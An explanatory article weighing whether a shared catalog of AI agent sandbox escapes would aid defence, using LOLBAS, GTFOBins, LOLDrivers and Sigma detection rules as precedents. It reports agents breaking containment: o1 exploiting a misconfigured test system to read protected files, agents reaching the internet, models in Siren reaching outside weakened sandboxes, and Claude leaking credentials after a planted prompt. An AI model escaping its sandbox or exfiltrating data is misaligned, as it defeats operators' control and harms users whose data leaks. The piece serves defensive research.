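# Shared catalogs of AI agent containment escapes

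## What containment, escape and a technique catalog are

A shared catalog of containment escapes would be a structured list of the ways AI agents get past the limits people set on them. Security teams already keep such lists for other attacks. LOLBAS, for example, records how intruders misuse the programs that come with Windows, and defenders use its entries to write detection rules and tests. It is unclear whether a similar list would help the people who build and run AI agents. That depends partly on what counts as an escape and partly on what a catalog can do that other records cannot.

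### Agents and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. A 2026 Federal Register notice from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* instead defines an agent by its autonomy, as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some freedom in how it reaches a goal.

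The split between model and scaffolding matters most for containment. The model only produces text. When that text contains a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result, and the model continues from there. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, therefore has to confine the commands, while the model itself may run elsewhere. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this setup in Inspect, the institute's testing framework, which sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

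An ordinary intruder has to break into a computer before running anything on it, but an agent can run commands from the start because somebody deliberately gave it a command line. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves aside how an attacker gains access and tests only whether the agent can get out of the sandbox.

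Containment is the set of technical limits that keep an agent's actions inside an intended boundary. The main alternative is supervision, which quickly becomes less effective. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Requests fell by 84% once Anthropic put a sandbox around the agent. Relying on the model to behave well is not enough either. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in such a case, since the request appeared to come from a legitimate user. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, but most of these figures describe failures,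 which makes them easier to believe.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network, but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host machine. Containers start fast and use few resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel can undermine every container on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, separated from the host by a hypervisor, the software that divides up the physical computer. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that standard containers are generally not a strong boundary by themselves. The centre treats a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the work does not need.

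Neither controls which outside services an agent may contact. That requires network limits, usually a firewall or a proxy with a list of allowed destinations. AISI's sandboxing protocol therefore rates tool, host and network isolation separately. A virtual machine with an open internet connection scores well on host isolation but badly on network isolation.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, combines the methods. Its code runs in a virtual machine that can access one folder the user picks, and the user's credentials stay outside the machine. In Anthropic's experience, the widely used isolation tools worked, but a network proxy the company had written itself failed.

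### Four ways for a boundary to fail

An escape, in the broad sense, is any event in which an agent has effects outside its intended boundary, whether or not it broke the isolation software. The test that Marchand and colleagues built uses a narrower definition, under which an agent escapes only if it reads a particular file on the host. This makes the test easy to score without dispute, but it excludes events that can do similar harm. In one case that an outside researcher disclosed to Anthropic, files left through a destination the agent had permission to contact. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

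Sorting escapes by where the boundary failed gives four classes:

- Broken isolation software: the agent exploits a flaw in the container software, the kernel or the hypervisor.
- A misconfigured boundary: the software works as designed, but somebody has left a setting open.
- A permitted channel: the agent takes a connection that it needs for its work and uses it for something its operators never meant to allow.
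- A trusted program outside: the agent stays in the sandbox and writes a file, and a program beyond the boundary later acts on what the agent wrote.

The trusted-program class is the least obvious. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) explains it to people who manage school computers, and *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers it for the trade press. Both draw on research by one firm, Pillar Security, so they count as one finding.

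It helps to keep the classes separate because different people have to make the repairs. The maker of the isolation software patches a flaw, while the operator has to find and close an open setting. If the escape used a permitted channel, someone must narrow the permission, which can be awkward when the product needs that channel to work. If a trusted program is at fault, the repair may fall to a developer who never thought of it as part of a sandbox.

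Agents do escape in practice. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes how agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems reached the open internet in May 2026. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested this behaviour under controlled conditions. Their test, Siren, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and simple measures at deployment cut that by up to 96%. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so the figures show what models do when a gap exists, but not how often gaps occur.

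### Four kinds of record

Suppose an agent escapes through a flaw in the software that starts containers. A vulnerability list would identify the flaw and the version that fixes it. A technique catalog would describe the general method and the traces it leaves. An incident database would record the date, the organisation and the damage, and a benchmark might include a rebuilt copy of the weak sandbox for testing other models.

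The standard vulnerability list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw in a product its own number. Administrators use it to check whether a product has a known flaw and in which versions. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) confirmed four entries that bear on agents. One affects runc, a program that many agent sandboxes use to start containers, one affects GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, and two affect Claude Code. The makers have patched all four, and an entry loses most of its practical use once everyone has installed the fix. CVE entries also cover only flaws in products, so a setting that one operator leaves open normally doesn't get a number.

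A technique catalog is a list of attack methods in which every entry has the same fields, typically what the method achieves, what access it requires and how a defender might notice it. People use it to learn how attackers achieve a given effect and what that would look like on their own machines. Many methods rely on features that work as intended, so an entry can stay useful for years after any particular flaw is fixed.

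Incident databases record what has gone wrong and for whom. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) aims to classify breakdowns between people and agents from documented failures, and treats public incident repositories as the available record. It notes that the entries are uneven, and that what passed between the person and the agent is among the least consistently recorded parts. A count from such a database probably reflects who reports incidents as much as how often they happen.

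A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure how well a model does under stated conditions. SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues, has 18 public tasks. According to UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute released only scenarios based on known classes of vulnerability and kept others private to protect security and the integrity of the test. A held-out test set like this matters because developers may train on public tasks, even by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than skill.

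These records draw on one another. Marchand and colleagues based their benchmark's layout on a survey of more than 200 container weaknesses, and used CVE databases to judge which ones matter in practice. They left out zero-days, flaws unknown to a product's maker, because they wanted a fixed target. A benchmark made this way also lacks any weaknesses missing from its sources.

### From a catalog entry to a detection rule

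Detection engineering is the work of writing, testing and maintaining rules that recognise attacks in recorded system activity, which engineers call telemetry. Telemetry shows which programs started, which program started them, and which network connections they opened. Each rule describes a pattern in these records. For example, a common rule raises an alert when a word processor launches a command line, because opening or editing a document rarely requires one.

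Although this seldom happens in normal use, some company will have a harmless template that does it, and each alert about that template is a false positive. If the engineer narrows the rule to exclude the template, it will miss an intruder whose activity resembles the template's. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose an organisation's computers start a million programs a day, and one of those launches is part of an attack. A rule that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless launches produces about 100 false alerts a day. Even if the rule never misses an attack, only about one alert in a hundred is real, and the staff soon stop looking closely.

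A technique catalog gives the engineer a pattern to search for. The engineer can also carry out the technique in a laboratory to test whether the alert appears.

All of this assumes that the telemetry exists, and with agents it may not. Anthropic found that the virtual machine used to contain Claude Cowork also kept out customers' security software, which could see only one opaque process from the host. In response, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it concedes that this is not live monitoring. Permitted channels pose a harder problem. When a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out through an approved service, the log shows a successful, authorised request, with nothing unusual for a rule to match. A catalog of escapes could therefore contain entries that no detection rule will ever match, and defending against those would require tighter limits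 on the agent.

### Early work on containment

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treated containment as a practical security problem before today's AI agents existed. It divided the problem into seven parts: threat modelling, the trade-off between security and usability, concrete mechanisms, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation, meaning that one failure should not bring down the whole system. Its design layered several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one would not free the AI, and added tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when something looks wrong. It warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to go off without cause.

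Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by how much of a burden it imposes. Heavy containment, such as limiting an AI's output to a few yes-or-no answers, needs strong theoretical grounds for believing that nothing can get around it. Medium containment adds a modest burden. Light containment, which includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, is simple and convenient enough that researchers will adopt it. Most containment of present-day agents is light by this scale, and Babcock and colleagues doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligent system.

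Two of their suggestions concern shared records. They advised builders to consult these records and treat a product's security history as a warning, because a search of CVE entries had found recent critical flaws in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at. They also wanted to keep details of the containment from the AI, a goal that public records can undermine. They thought this was more feasible than ordinary secrecy because researchers control everything a contained system learns from. That premise is much weaker now that developers train models on large amounts of public text and many agents can search the web. An agent may therefore learn whatever a public catalog contains.

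OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (2024), the safety document released with the model, describes an early case. According to Marchand and colleagues, o1 was working on a security exercise when it found a misconfigured part of the testing system and used it to read protected files. A list of product flaws would have been little help, because the fault was an open setting. A technique catalog could have included that kind of mistake, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to check the settings against it.

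Nine cases, four from established security practice and five from AI, offer evidence on whether a shared catalog of escapes would improve the containment of AI agents. The same three tests apply to each. The first is whether the catalog improved defence, as shown by a specific rule, block or corrected setting that came from it. The second is whether anyone can measure its coverage, the share of its entries that a defence detects or blocks, or that a test exercises. A defence that catches 40 of 50 entries has 80% coverage, but that figure excludes techniques nobody has listed. The third is whether the catalog helped attackers, or the agents themselves, do anything they could not already have done with public information.

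## How LOLBAS and GTFOBins catalog misused system programs

LOLBAS and GTFOBins are a good first case because the programs they list work as designed. A Windows computer already has hundreds of programs on it, and some can download files, run code or change security settings. An intruder who uses these has less need to bring in a tool that antivirus software might recognise. Security people call this living off the land. There is usually no flaw to patch, so defenders have to recognise the misuse or restrict the program.

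### Where the catalogs came from

Christopher Campbell and Matt Graeber coined the phrase "living off the land" at DerbyCon 3, a 2013 hacker conference, according to *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)* (2018), the LOLBAS project's account of itself. Philip Goh later proposed the name "LOLBin" in a Twitter discussion about what to call a binary (a compiled program) that an attacker can use for something beyond its original purpose, and 69% of voters in an online poll agreed. Jimmy Bayne then added "LOLScript".

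According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the GTFOBins repository dates to 21 May 2018 and the present LOLBAS repository to 8 June 2018. The two projects had close ties from the start, and the LOLBAS maintainers thank the GTFOBins team for help with their website. LOLBAS lists seven maintainers, including Bayne and the founder, Oddvar Moe. Volunteers have run the project in their own time for eight years, which is probably relevant to anyone planning a catalog of agent escapes.

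GTFOBins describes itself as a list of Unix programs that can bypass local security restrictions "in misconfigured systems". The focus on misconfiguration distinguishes it from LOLBAS. A GTFOBins entry often matters only because somebody gave a program more rights than it needed, for example by letting an ordinary user run a text editor as administrator. This is close to the misconfigured boundary among the four classes of escape. Since most containers run Linux, many of the listed programs are also present inside agent sandboxes. By June 2026 the project had 13,351 stars on GitHub, according to GitPedia's *GTFOBins.github.io*. Stars are bookmarks, so the count measures how well known the list is but not how people use it.

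### What LOLBAS admits and what it leaves out

A file must meet three conditions to enter LOLBAS. It must carry Microsoft's digital signature, which proves where it came from, and either come with Windows or be available from Microsoft. It must have some "unexpected" function beyond its documented purpose. That function must be useful to an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and usually state-backed group of attackers, or to a red team, which an organisation hires to attack it as a test.

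An early version of LOLBAS accepted software from any "reputable" vendor or open-source body and left doubtful cases to the judgement of the security community. The present rule is much easier to apply because anyone can check a signature, but it excludes programs from other companies, even those installed on every computer in an organisation.

LOLBAS makes one exception to the second condition and lists an intended function if it gets around application allowlisting, a defence that lets only approved programs run. Most Windows programs can be made to contact another machine in a way that leaks material for an attack on the user's password, so listing them all would not help a defender decide where to look. The maintainers explicitly reject such submissions because the behaviour is so common, unless the program uses an unusual network port or gives up credentials directly.

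A catalog of agent escapes could copy the exclusion, but copying LOLBAS's "unexpected function" condition unchanged would leave out many of the escapes that use a permitted channel. In these escapes, the agent often uses a service for its intended purpose, such as uploading a file. The unexpected part is who sent the file and why.

### The fields of an entry

LOLBAS publishes its whole list as a data file. Each entry starts with the program's name, its ordinary purpose, the contributor and the date. It then has one block for each misuse, with a working command, a description, what an attacker would use it for, a category such as "download" or "execute", the privileges needed, the versions of Windows affected, and a number from ATT&CK, the catalog of attacker behaviour kept by the US non-profit MITRE. The entry ends with the program's usual locations on disk, followed by links to detection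 rules and to the posts in which researchers first described the misuse.

One of the best-known entries covers Certutil, which Windows administrators use to handle digital certificates. LOLBAS's *Certutil.exe* documents seven misuses:

| Function | Number of methods | Privileges needed | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | 3 | ordinary user | fetch a file from the internet |
| Alternate data streams | 1 | ordinary user | fetch a file and store it in a hidden part of another file |
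| Encode | 1 | ordinary user | disguise a file's contents |
| Decode | 2 | ordinary user | restore a disguised file |

The seven methods correspond to four ATT&CK technique IDs, and most work on every version from Windows Vista to Windows 11. The privileges column is probably the most informative for a defender, because it shows that an intruder who has taken over any employee's account can use all seven without administrator rights.

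In the April 2026 copy of the data file, LOLBAS links the Certutil entry to eight detection rules: three in the Sigma format, two from the security company Elastic and three from Splunk, which sells software for searching logs. The entry also lists three indicators in plain words, including that Certutil creates new files on disk. Eight rules may be more than usual because Certutil is famous, but eleven of the first twelve entries alphabetically link to at least one Sigma rule. The exception is the newest of the twelve, a Remote Desktop utility added in July 2025, which has an indicator but no rule. Some entries also link to Microsoft's list of programs it recommends blocking.

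### From an entry to a working rule

Suppose an engineer reads the Certutil entry and wants an alert when somebody uses the program to download a file. The engineer first needs logs that include the command line of each program launch, meaning the full text of the instruction that started it. Windows can record this in its own security log or, in more detail, through Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024), part of the manual for an investigation tool, points out that a shared rule may refer to "process creation" events without specifying which log it means, and that different products give the same field different names. Somebody has to map the rule's names onto the local ones. If the mapping is wrong, the rule can run for months without matching anything.

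The next step is to write the pattern down as a rule, and most public rules of this kind use Sigma. Sigma is a text format for describing events in a log, and converters translate each rule into the query language of whichever product an organisation owns. The Sigma project keeps more than 3,000 rules, which other detection engineers review. Before Sigma, an engineer who wrote a good search had no standard way to share it with someone who used different software.

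*Suspicious Download Via Certutil.EXE* (Roth, Ribeiro and Bencherchali, 2023) gives the rule for this case. An event must meet three conditions to match. The program must be Certutil, identified either by its file name or by the original name stored inside the file, so a renamed copy still matches. The command line must contain one of three options, and it must also contain the start of a web address. LOLBAS lists the same three options for downloading, so the rule addresses every download method in the LOLBAS entry.

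The rule cites the LOLBAS page, which directly links the catalog to a defence, but the page is one of six references. The others include Microsoft's documentation, two write-ups of real attacks, and two posts by researchers that LOLBAS lists among its sources. Roth and colleagues could perhaps have written the same rule from those posts, but LOLBAS gathered the methods in one place, where an engineer could check that none was missing.

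Detection rules are reviewed after they are written. In Sigma's *Rule Creation Guide*, a rule starts as "experimental" and moves through "test" to "stable", and its author must describe likely false positives and choose one of five severity levels. The Certutil rule has status "test" and level "medium", and its false positives are listed only as "Unknown". It was last changed in December 2025, almost three years after it was written, and now has a regression test, a recorded example that the rule must still match after every edit. Splunk tests a similar rule by replaying stored event data, and *CertUtil Download With VerifyCtl and Split Arguments* reports that the rule passes. Splunk also gives that rule a risk score of 90, but the score is based on two numbers chosen by the rule's author, so it reflects a judgement and not a measured error rate.

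The organisation that installs a rule does most of the tuning. Swan notes in *What Are SIGMA Rules* that one network may use an administration tool every day while another forbids it. The writer of a public rule cannot know which kind of network it will run on. The ASGARD Manual's *Sigma* chapter, written for a commercial monitoring product, describes the usual remedy, in which the customer adds filters for known harmless events on top of the shared rule and the filters stay in place when the rule is updated.

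Detection rules can also stop working over time. SCYTHE, a company that sells attack simulation, ran a full test of 57 rules covering ordinary and serious threats such as credential theft. It found that 87.7% passed, while the other seven had silently stopped working. The sample is small and SCYTHE has a product to sell, but the result suggests that the number of rules linked from a catalog is not a reliable measure of protection.

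Commercial products also distribute detection rules and the LOLBAS catalog. Fortinet's *Public Domain Built-in Rules* lists Sigma rules that the company ships in its monitoring software, so customers may be running them without having heard of Sigma. Cortex Marketplace's *LOLBAS Feed* and Filigran's *LolBas Project* load the catalog into security platforms. These feeds mostly give analysts background on programs they have already noticed, and they don't detect anything until someone writes a rule.

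Sigma's list of related work includes Agent Threat Rules, a format that covers attacks on AI agents, such as planted instructions, and exports its rules to Sigma. Sigma can therefore evidently express rules about agents. Running them requires telemetry that may not exist, as Anthropic's experience with an opaque virtual machine showed.

### What governments told defenders in 2024

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) and nine other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand published a guide to living-off-the-land attacks. The agencies had found Chinese and Russian state-backed groups using these techniques to stay inside critical infrastructure. NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) notes that the guide followed a joint advisory of May 2023. The Australian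 government's page for the guide shows no revision after 8 February 2024.

The guide refers defenders to LOLBAS and GTFOBins by name, so the agencies evidently judged that the lists help defenders even though attackers can read them too. Most of the guide, however, covers measures that a catalog can't provide. CISA asks organisations to turn on detailed logging, store the logs where an intruder cannot alter them, and record which programs each kind of user normally runs and how (a baseline). It also recommends allowing only a small set of administration tools and blocking or raising an alert on the rest.

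According to the guide, CISA's red teams often use publicly known living-off-the-land techniques against government agencies and other organisations, and the defenders rarely notice. LOLBAS had already been public for more than five years when the guide appeared, but many organisations were unable to use that knowledge. The guide attributes this to default logging, missing baselines, untuned detection products, and blanket exceptions for tools that administrators like. It also describes attackers who abbreviate a command's options so that it still works but no longer matches a rule written for the full spelling. A catalog of agent escapes would have the same problem wherever operators keep poor records of what their agents do.

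### Measuring the misuse

For years the evidence that attackers lived off the land was mostly anecdotal. Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues (2021) made the first large measurement in *Survivalism*. They collected 31.8 million Windows samples and obtained 16.0 million behaviour reports, which record what a program did when run automatically in a sandbox. They searched the reports for launches of programs that an attacker could misuse, taking many of the names from LOLBAS, and counted a sample as living off the land if it launched at least one.

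On average, 9.41% of samples in the collections of commodity (mass-produced) malware used these system programs, compared with 26.26% of malware from targeted attacks by APT groups and 2.05% of harmless programs. Barr-Smith and colleagues regard their numbers as a lower bound, partly because some malware detects that it is in a sandbox and does nothing. They also left out intruders typing commands by hand, who may well use these programs more.

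Barr-Smith and colleagues note among their limitations that unexpected functions, the kind LOLBAS documents, made up less than 2% of the use they measured. Malware mostly used the programs for their intended purposes, such as changing the registry (the Windows database of settings), scheduling a task or stopping another program. LOLBAS therefore covers the surprising uses well but has little on the common ones. Its maintainers chose this deliberately, and it may be the right choice for a reference work, since readers don't need a catalog to learn what a program is normally used for. But a defence built only from LOLBAS entries would miss most of the activity in these samples.

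The antivirus tests in the same paper bear more directly on whether publication improves defence. The team tested ten popular antivirus products against six built-in programs, using each program to start a hidden remote-control connection, as an intruder might. The products caught four of the 60 attempts. The techniques were already well known, so public documentation alone had not led most of these companies to detect them.

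Barr-Smith and colleagues then sent every company a detailed private report with more than 90 days' notice, and repeated the tests nine months after the first round. The products caught 25 of 60 attempts. Three products caught all six techniques, while two still caught none. But when the team changed the hidden program and not the command that launched it, 19 of the 25 blocked attempts succeeded. So at most six of the blocks can have depended on the technique, and the other 19 depended on the particular sample the researchers had supplied.

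The experiment had no comparison group of companies that received no report, and some companies might have improved over the nine months anyway, so it can't quite show that private reports work where public lists don't. Kaspersky did add detections as a direct result of its report. Others replied that a rule would raise too many false alarms, and a few ignored the report. The products tested were also consumer-grade and from around 2020. Business monitoring tools, which record more context, might have done better.

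Later figures come mostly from security companies and look much higher. Bitdefender, an antivirus maker, analyzed 700,000 security incidents and found that 84% of high-severity attacks involved these programs (The Hacker News, 2025). The security company Sophos found 187 different Microsoft LOLBins in nearly 200 cases it handled in the first half of 2024, with abuse up 51% on 2023 and 83% since 2021 (IT-Online). In its next report, on cases handled in 2024, Sophos (2025) wrote that such abuse "explodes".

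The difference between 9% and 84% is not evidence of growth, because the two studies counted different things. Barr-Smith and colleagues counted individual malware files, each run alone for a short time. Bitdefender counted whole incidents, in which a human attacker may run dozens of commands over days, and a single use of a system program was enough for an incident to count. The 84% figure also covers only severe incidents. The Sophos figures are comparable over time, but they describe only customers who called Sophos in.

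### Why a program's name is weak evidence

In the figures from *Survivalism*, commodity malware launched a listed program about 4.6 times as often as harmless software did. The difference is real, but it is weak grounds for an alert. If one new program in 1,000 is malicious, the chance that one which launches a listed program is malicious is still only about one in 220. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals love this little-known Microsoft tool a lot*, which covers the same Bitdefender data, reports that PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool that attackers favour, appeared on 73% of computers.

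Invented numbers show what this does to a rule. Take a company with 5,000 computers, each of which runs a certain built-in program four times a day for harmless reasons. Over 30 days that makes 600,000 harmless launches. In the same month an intruder runs the program ten times. Write *h* for the harmless launches and *a* for the hostile ones, and let the rule match a share *f* of the harmless and a share *s* of the hostile. The share of alerts that are real is then

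*sa* / (*sa* + *fh*).

A rule that names only the program matches everything, so *s* and *f* are both 1. The company gets about 20,000 alerts a day, and one in 60,001 is real. The engineer can now add conditions one at a time:

| What the rule requires | Harmless launches matched | Hostile launches matched | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's name | 600,000 | 10 | 1 in 60,001 |
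| Also an option for downloading | 3,000 | 9 | about 1 in 334 |
| Also an address given as bare numbers | 60 | 6 | 1 in 11 |
| Also not the account that installs updates | 10 | 5 | 1 in 3 |

One person can handle fifteen alerts a month, but the rule now misses half of the hostile launches, including one by an intruder who had taken over the update account. This may be acceptable, because the ten launches belong to one intrusion and a single alert can expose it. Missing half would be much more serious if the intruder had run the program only once.

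By the same formula, for at least half of the alerts to be real, *fh* must be no larger than *sa*, so a rule that catches every hostile launch may match no more than one harmless launch in 60,000. Very few conditions are that selective alone, so working rules combine several. Bencherchali's *Suspicious File Downloaded From Direct IP Via Certutil.EXE* adds the condition about bare numbers to the Certutil pattern, requiring a numeric address in place of a named website, and raises the severity from medium to high. Other useful context includes which program started this one, which user was logged in and at what hour, and whether the computer has ever done this before. CISA gives the example of a program that an organisation always runs with the same command line or from the same account, so that any other use deserves a look.

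Some engineers prefer to have a model learn the conditions. *Living off the Land (LotL) Classifier Open-Source Project*, by Cotaie, Boros and colleagues, describes one that Adobe's security team built because an attacker's commands and a system administrator's can look nearly identical. A classifier learns from labelled examples and can weigh many weak signs together, whereas a Sigma rule either matches or doesn't. A catalog can supply examples of hostile use for training. But a classifier, like a rule, can raise many false alarms even with a low error rate. In the invented company, one that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless launches would raise 600 false alarms a month.

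The base rate of legitimate use could be higher or lower for AI agents than for people. A coding agent downloads packages, compiles programs and runs scripts all day, so rules that distinguish an office clerk from an intruder would flag it constantly. But an agent with a narrow job in a fresh sandbox may behave far more regularly than any employee, so a rule for it could be strict without raising many false alarms.

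### Whether the catalog is a menu for attackers

Anyone can read LOLBAS, so an obvious objection is that it helps criminals. The maintainers accept only functions that would help an attacker, sort them by the attacker's goal, and supply working commands. SpecterOps documents a tool that searches a computer for programs on the list. It says defenders can use the tool to learn which programs need watching, while red teams can use it to find ways to steal credentials or alternatives when their usual tools are blocked. A criminal could use it the same way red teams do.

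Those who argue that the catalog does harm usually point out that abuse has grown while it has been available. The 83% rise since 2021 that Sophos reported is consistent with this, but it has other possible explanations. Better detection of custom malware would push attackers toward programs that are already installed, and Sophos may have seen a different mix of cases. Analysts also recognise a LOLBin partly because it is on a list, so a longer list can raise the count even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

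The history suggests that the catalog is not the main cause of this misuse. Barr-Smith and colleagues show that Turla, an espionage group, was already using several built-in programs in 2014, four years before the LOLBAS repository opened, though it used more of them in 2018. The term "living off the land" is older still. In the study's data, the heaviest users were also the skilled groups, who least need a catalog. This last finding is only suggestive, since skilled groups have stronger reasons to hide and can read LOLBAS like anyone else.

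Showing that listing a function changes how often attackers use it would require a comparison over time. A researcher could count attacks that used each function before and after its entry date, then compare the change with that for similar unlisted functions. Bitdefender, Sophos, and Barr-Smith and colleagues counted use but did not attempt this. Studies of published exploit code have come closer, but exploit code is a different kind of information.

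Netsh, a Windows tool for network settings, shows how easily the two kinds of evidence get mixed up. Barr-Smith and colleagues added it and one other program to LOLBAS. They documented that Netsh can load an attacker's code, although the malware they had observed used it only to change firewall settings. In 2025 TechRadar reported that Netsh was the most abused tool in Bitdefender's data. That does not show that the LOLBAS entry taught attackers anything, because a ranking by program does not separate loading code from changing firewall settings. Changing firewall settings is an ordinary job for Netsh, and malware was using it for that before the entry existed.

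Listing techniques already in wide use probably does little extra harm, and the detection rules that cite the list show its benefit. Listing new discoveries is harder to justify. The Remote Desktop utility added to LOLBAS in July 2025 came with a working method that an attacker could try the same day, and in April 2026 the entry still had no detection rule. LOLBAS could shorten the delay between publication and detection by holding back each new entry until someone has written a rule for it.

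## How LOLDrivers turned a shared list into blocking rules

LOLDrivers is a public catalog of Windows drivers that attackers misuse. A driver is a program that lets Windows operate hardware or gives an application low-level access to the machine. Most LOLDrivers entries identify particular files, whereas a LOLBAS entry describes something a program can do. A defender can therefore set Windows to block the listed files without having to recognise an attack in progress.

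### Why attackers bring a driver with them

Drivers run in the kernel, where a single flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Since 64-bit Vista, Windows has therefore required every driver to carry a digital signature. Attackers get around this by bringing a legitimate company's driver that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Security people call this "bring your own vulnerable driver", or BYOVD. Monzani, Parata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* that a fix from the driver's maker doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker carries a copy of the old version.

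Only an administrator can load a driver, so the attacker must already have a great deal of control over the computer. Monzani and colleagues explain why such an attacker still wants one. Windows protects certain processes even from administrators, and modern security software runs as one of them, so only code in the kernel can shut it down. According to ESET's *EDR killers explained*, published in March 2026, ransomware gangs typically do this just before they encrypt the victim's files. (EDR, endpoint detection and response, is the monitoring software that companies run on their computers.)

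Flawed drivers are easier to block than a program like Certutil because Windows checks every driver before loading it, and few people need an old, flawed version. TechRadar's *Microsoft takes action to eliminate potential Windows 11 vulnerability* reports that Microsoft's blocklist can match a driver by its file name, version number, signing certificate, or hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Defenders don't have to work out what the user intended, so most of the false alarms go away. However, blocking a driver also affects anyone who still needs it.

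### Microsoft's list and the missing updates

In December 2021, Microsoft (2021) opened a centre where researchers could report dangerous drivers, and said that Windows Update automatically kept its driver blocklist current. The following year, the security researcher Will Dormann found that Windows Update was not doing this. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years* reports that many machines had gone almost three years without an update to the list. Microsoft rewrote its guidance to say that the list changed only with each major Windows release.

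In October 2022 Microsoft released a fix that gave older versions of Windows the same driver blocklist as the newest one. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft fixes driver blocklist placing users at risk from BYOVD attacks* (2022) suggested that attacks that year might have done less damage if the list had worked as promised. Many computers had been missing entries that were on Microsoft's online list, and an administrator who read that list had no reason to suspect they were missing.

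Microsoft has enabled the blocklist by default since the 2022 update to Windows 11. It maintains a smaller version on ordinary computers and a fuller one that administrators can download and install. The difference between them has its own CVE number. Mondoo's *CVE-2022-50238* gives Microsoft's explanation that the smaller list avoids compatibility problems for general users, while organisations can adopt the full one at the risk of breaking something.

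### What a LOLDrivers entry contains

LOLDrivers dates from 2023, according to the references in *The Windows IOCTL Census* (2026), a study of driver interfaces. LOLDrivers' *About Living Off The Land Drivers* credits the idea to Michael Haag, who built the project with Jose Enrique Hernandez and Nasreddine Bencherchali. Hernandez also helps maintain LOLBAS, and Bencherchali helps maintain Sigma. The name "Living Off The Land Drivers" is slightly misleading, since attackers usually bring the driver with them, although some use one already installed.

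A typical entry is Haag (2026), in *GameDriverX64.sys*, which covers a signed driver from a computer game. It gives the publisher, the CVE number of the flaw, three kinds of hash, and a link to the report of the ransomware attack in which the driver appeared. It also supplies detection rules in three formats:

- YARA rules search files on disk, and one version looks for copies under a different name.
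- Sigma rules search logs for the driver loading, either by name or by hash.
- Sysmon configurations come in one version that raises an alert and another that blocks the file.

The page also has a command for loading the driver and a download of the driver itself.

LOLDrivers offers block policies that an administrator can install, and Microsoft security specialists have published a search that downloads the LOLDrivers hashes and checks them alongside Microsoft's list. Tenable's *Detecting Risky Third-party Drivers on Windows Assets* describes a vulnerability scanner that uses the catalog to flag drivers already on a machine. This is good evidence that defenders use the catalog, but none of these sources includes a count of the attacks it has stopped.

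Even exact identifiers need upkeep. Degasperi (2026) describes a Sigma rule that his team ran with the LOLDrivers indicators written into it. The team had to edit the rule whenever the catalog changed, and it grew steadily longer and harder to maintain. He recommends storing the indicators separately and having the rule look them up, so that the data can change without changes to the logic. A catalog of agent escapes could plan for this from the start by publishing its identifiers as a data feed.

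### How the two lists compare

The size gap between the lists depends on whether one counts entries or files. LOLDrivers had 713 driver entries in November 2026, but a single entry can cover several files. Monzani and colleagues counted 1,805 files in LOLDrivers and 420 unique hashes on Microsoft's list. Their figures may be about two years old, since Vinopal (2024) had already counted more than 1,800 files in LOLDrivers in June 2024 for *Breaking Boundaries*, a study for the security company Check Point.

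Microsoft probably covers more than 23% of the catalog (420 divided by 1,805), because a Microsoft rule can also name a certificate or a version number and so block many files at once. A better measure is to try loading each driver with Microsoft's protection switched on. LOLDrivers has a column for this result, but it read "Unknown" for the twelve newest drivers on its front page, all added in October 2026.

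| | LOLDrivers | Microsoft's downloadable list | Microsoft's list on each computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what goes in | project maintainers, from public submissions | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Speed of update | at least 12 drivers in October 2026 | usually ahead of the list on computers | typically once or twice a year, with occasional extras |
| What it blocks by default | nothing until a defender installs a policy | nothing until an administrator installs it | listed drivers, on Windows 11 since the 2022 update |

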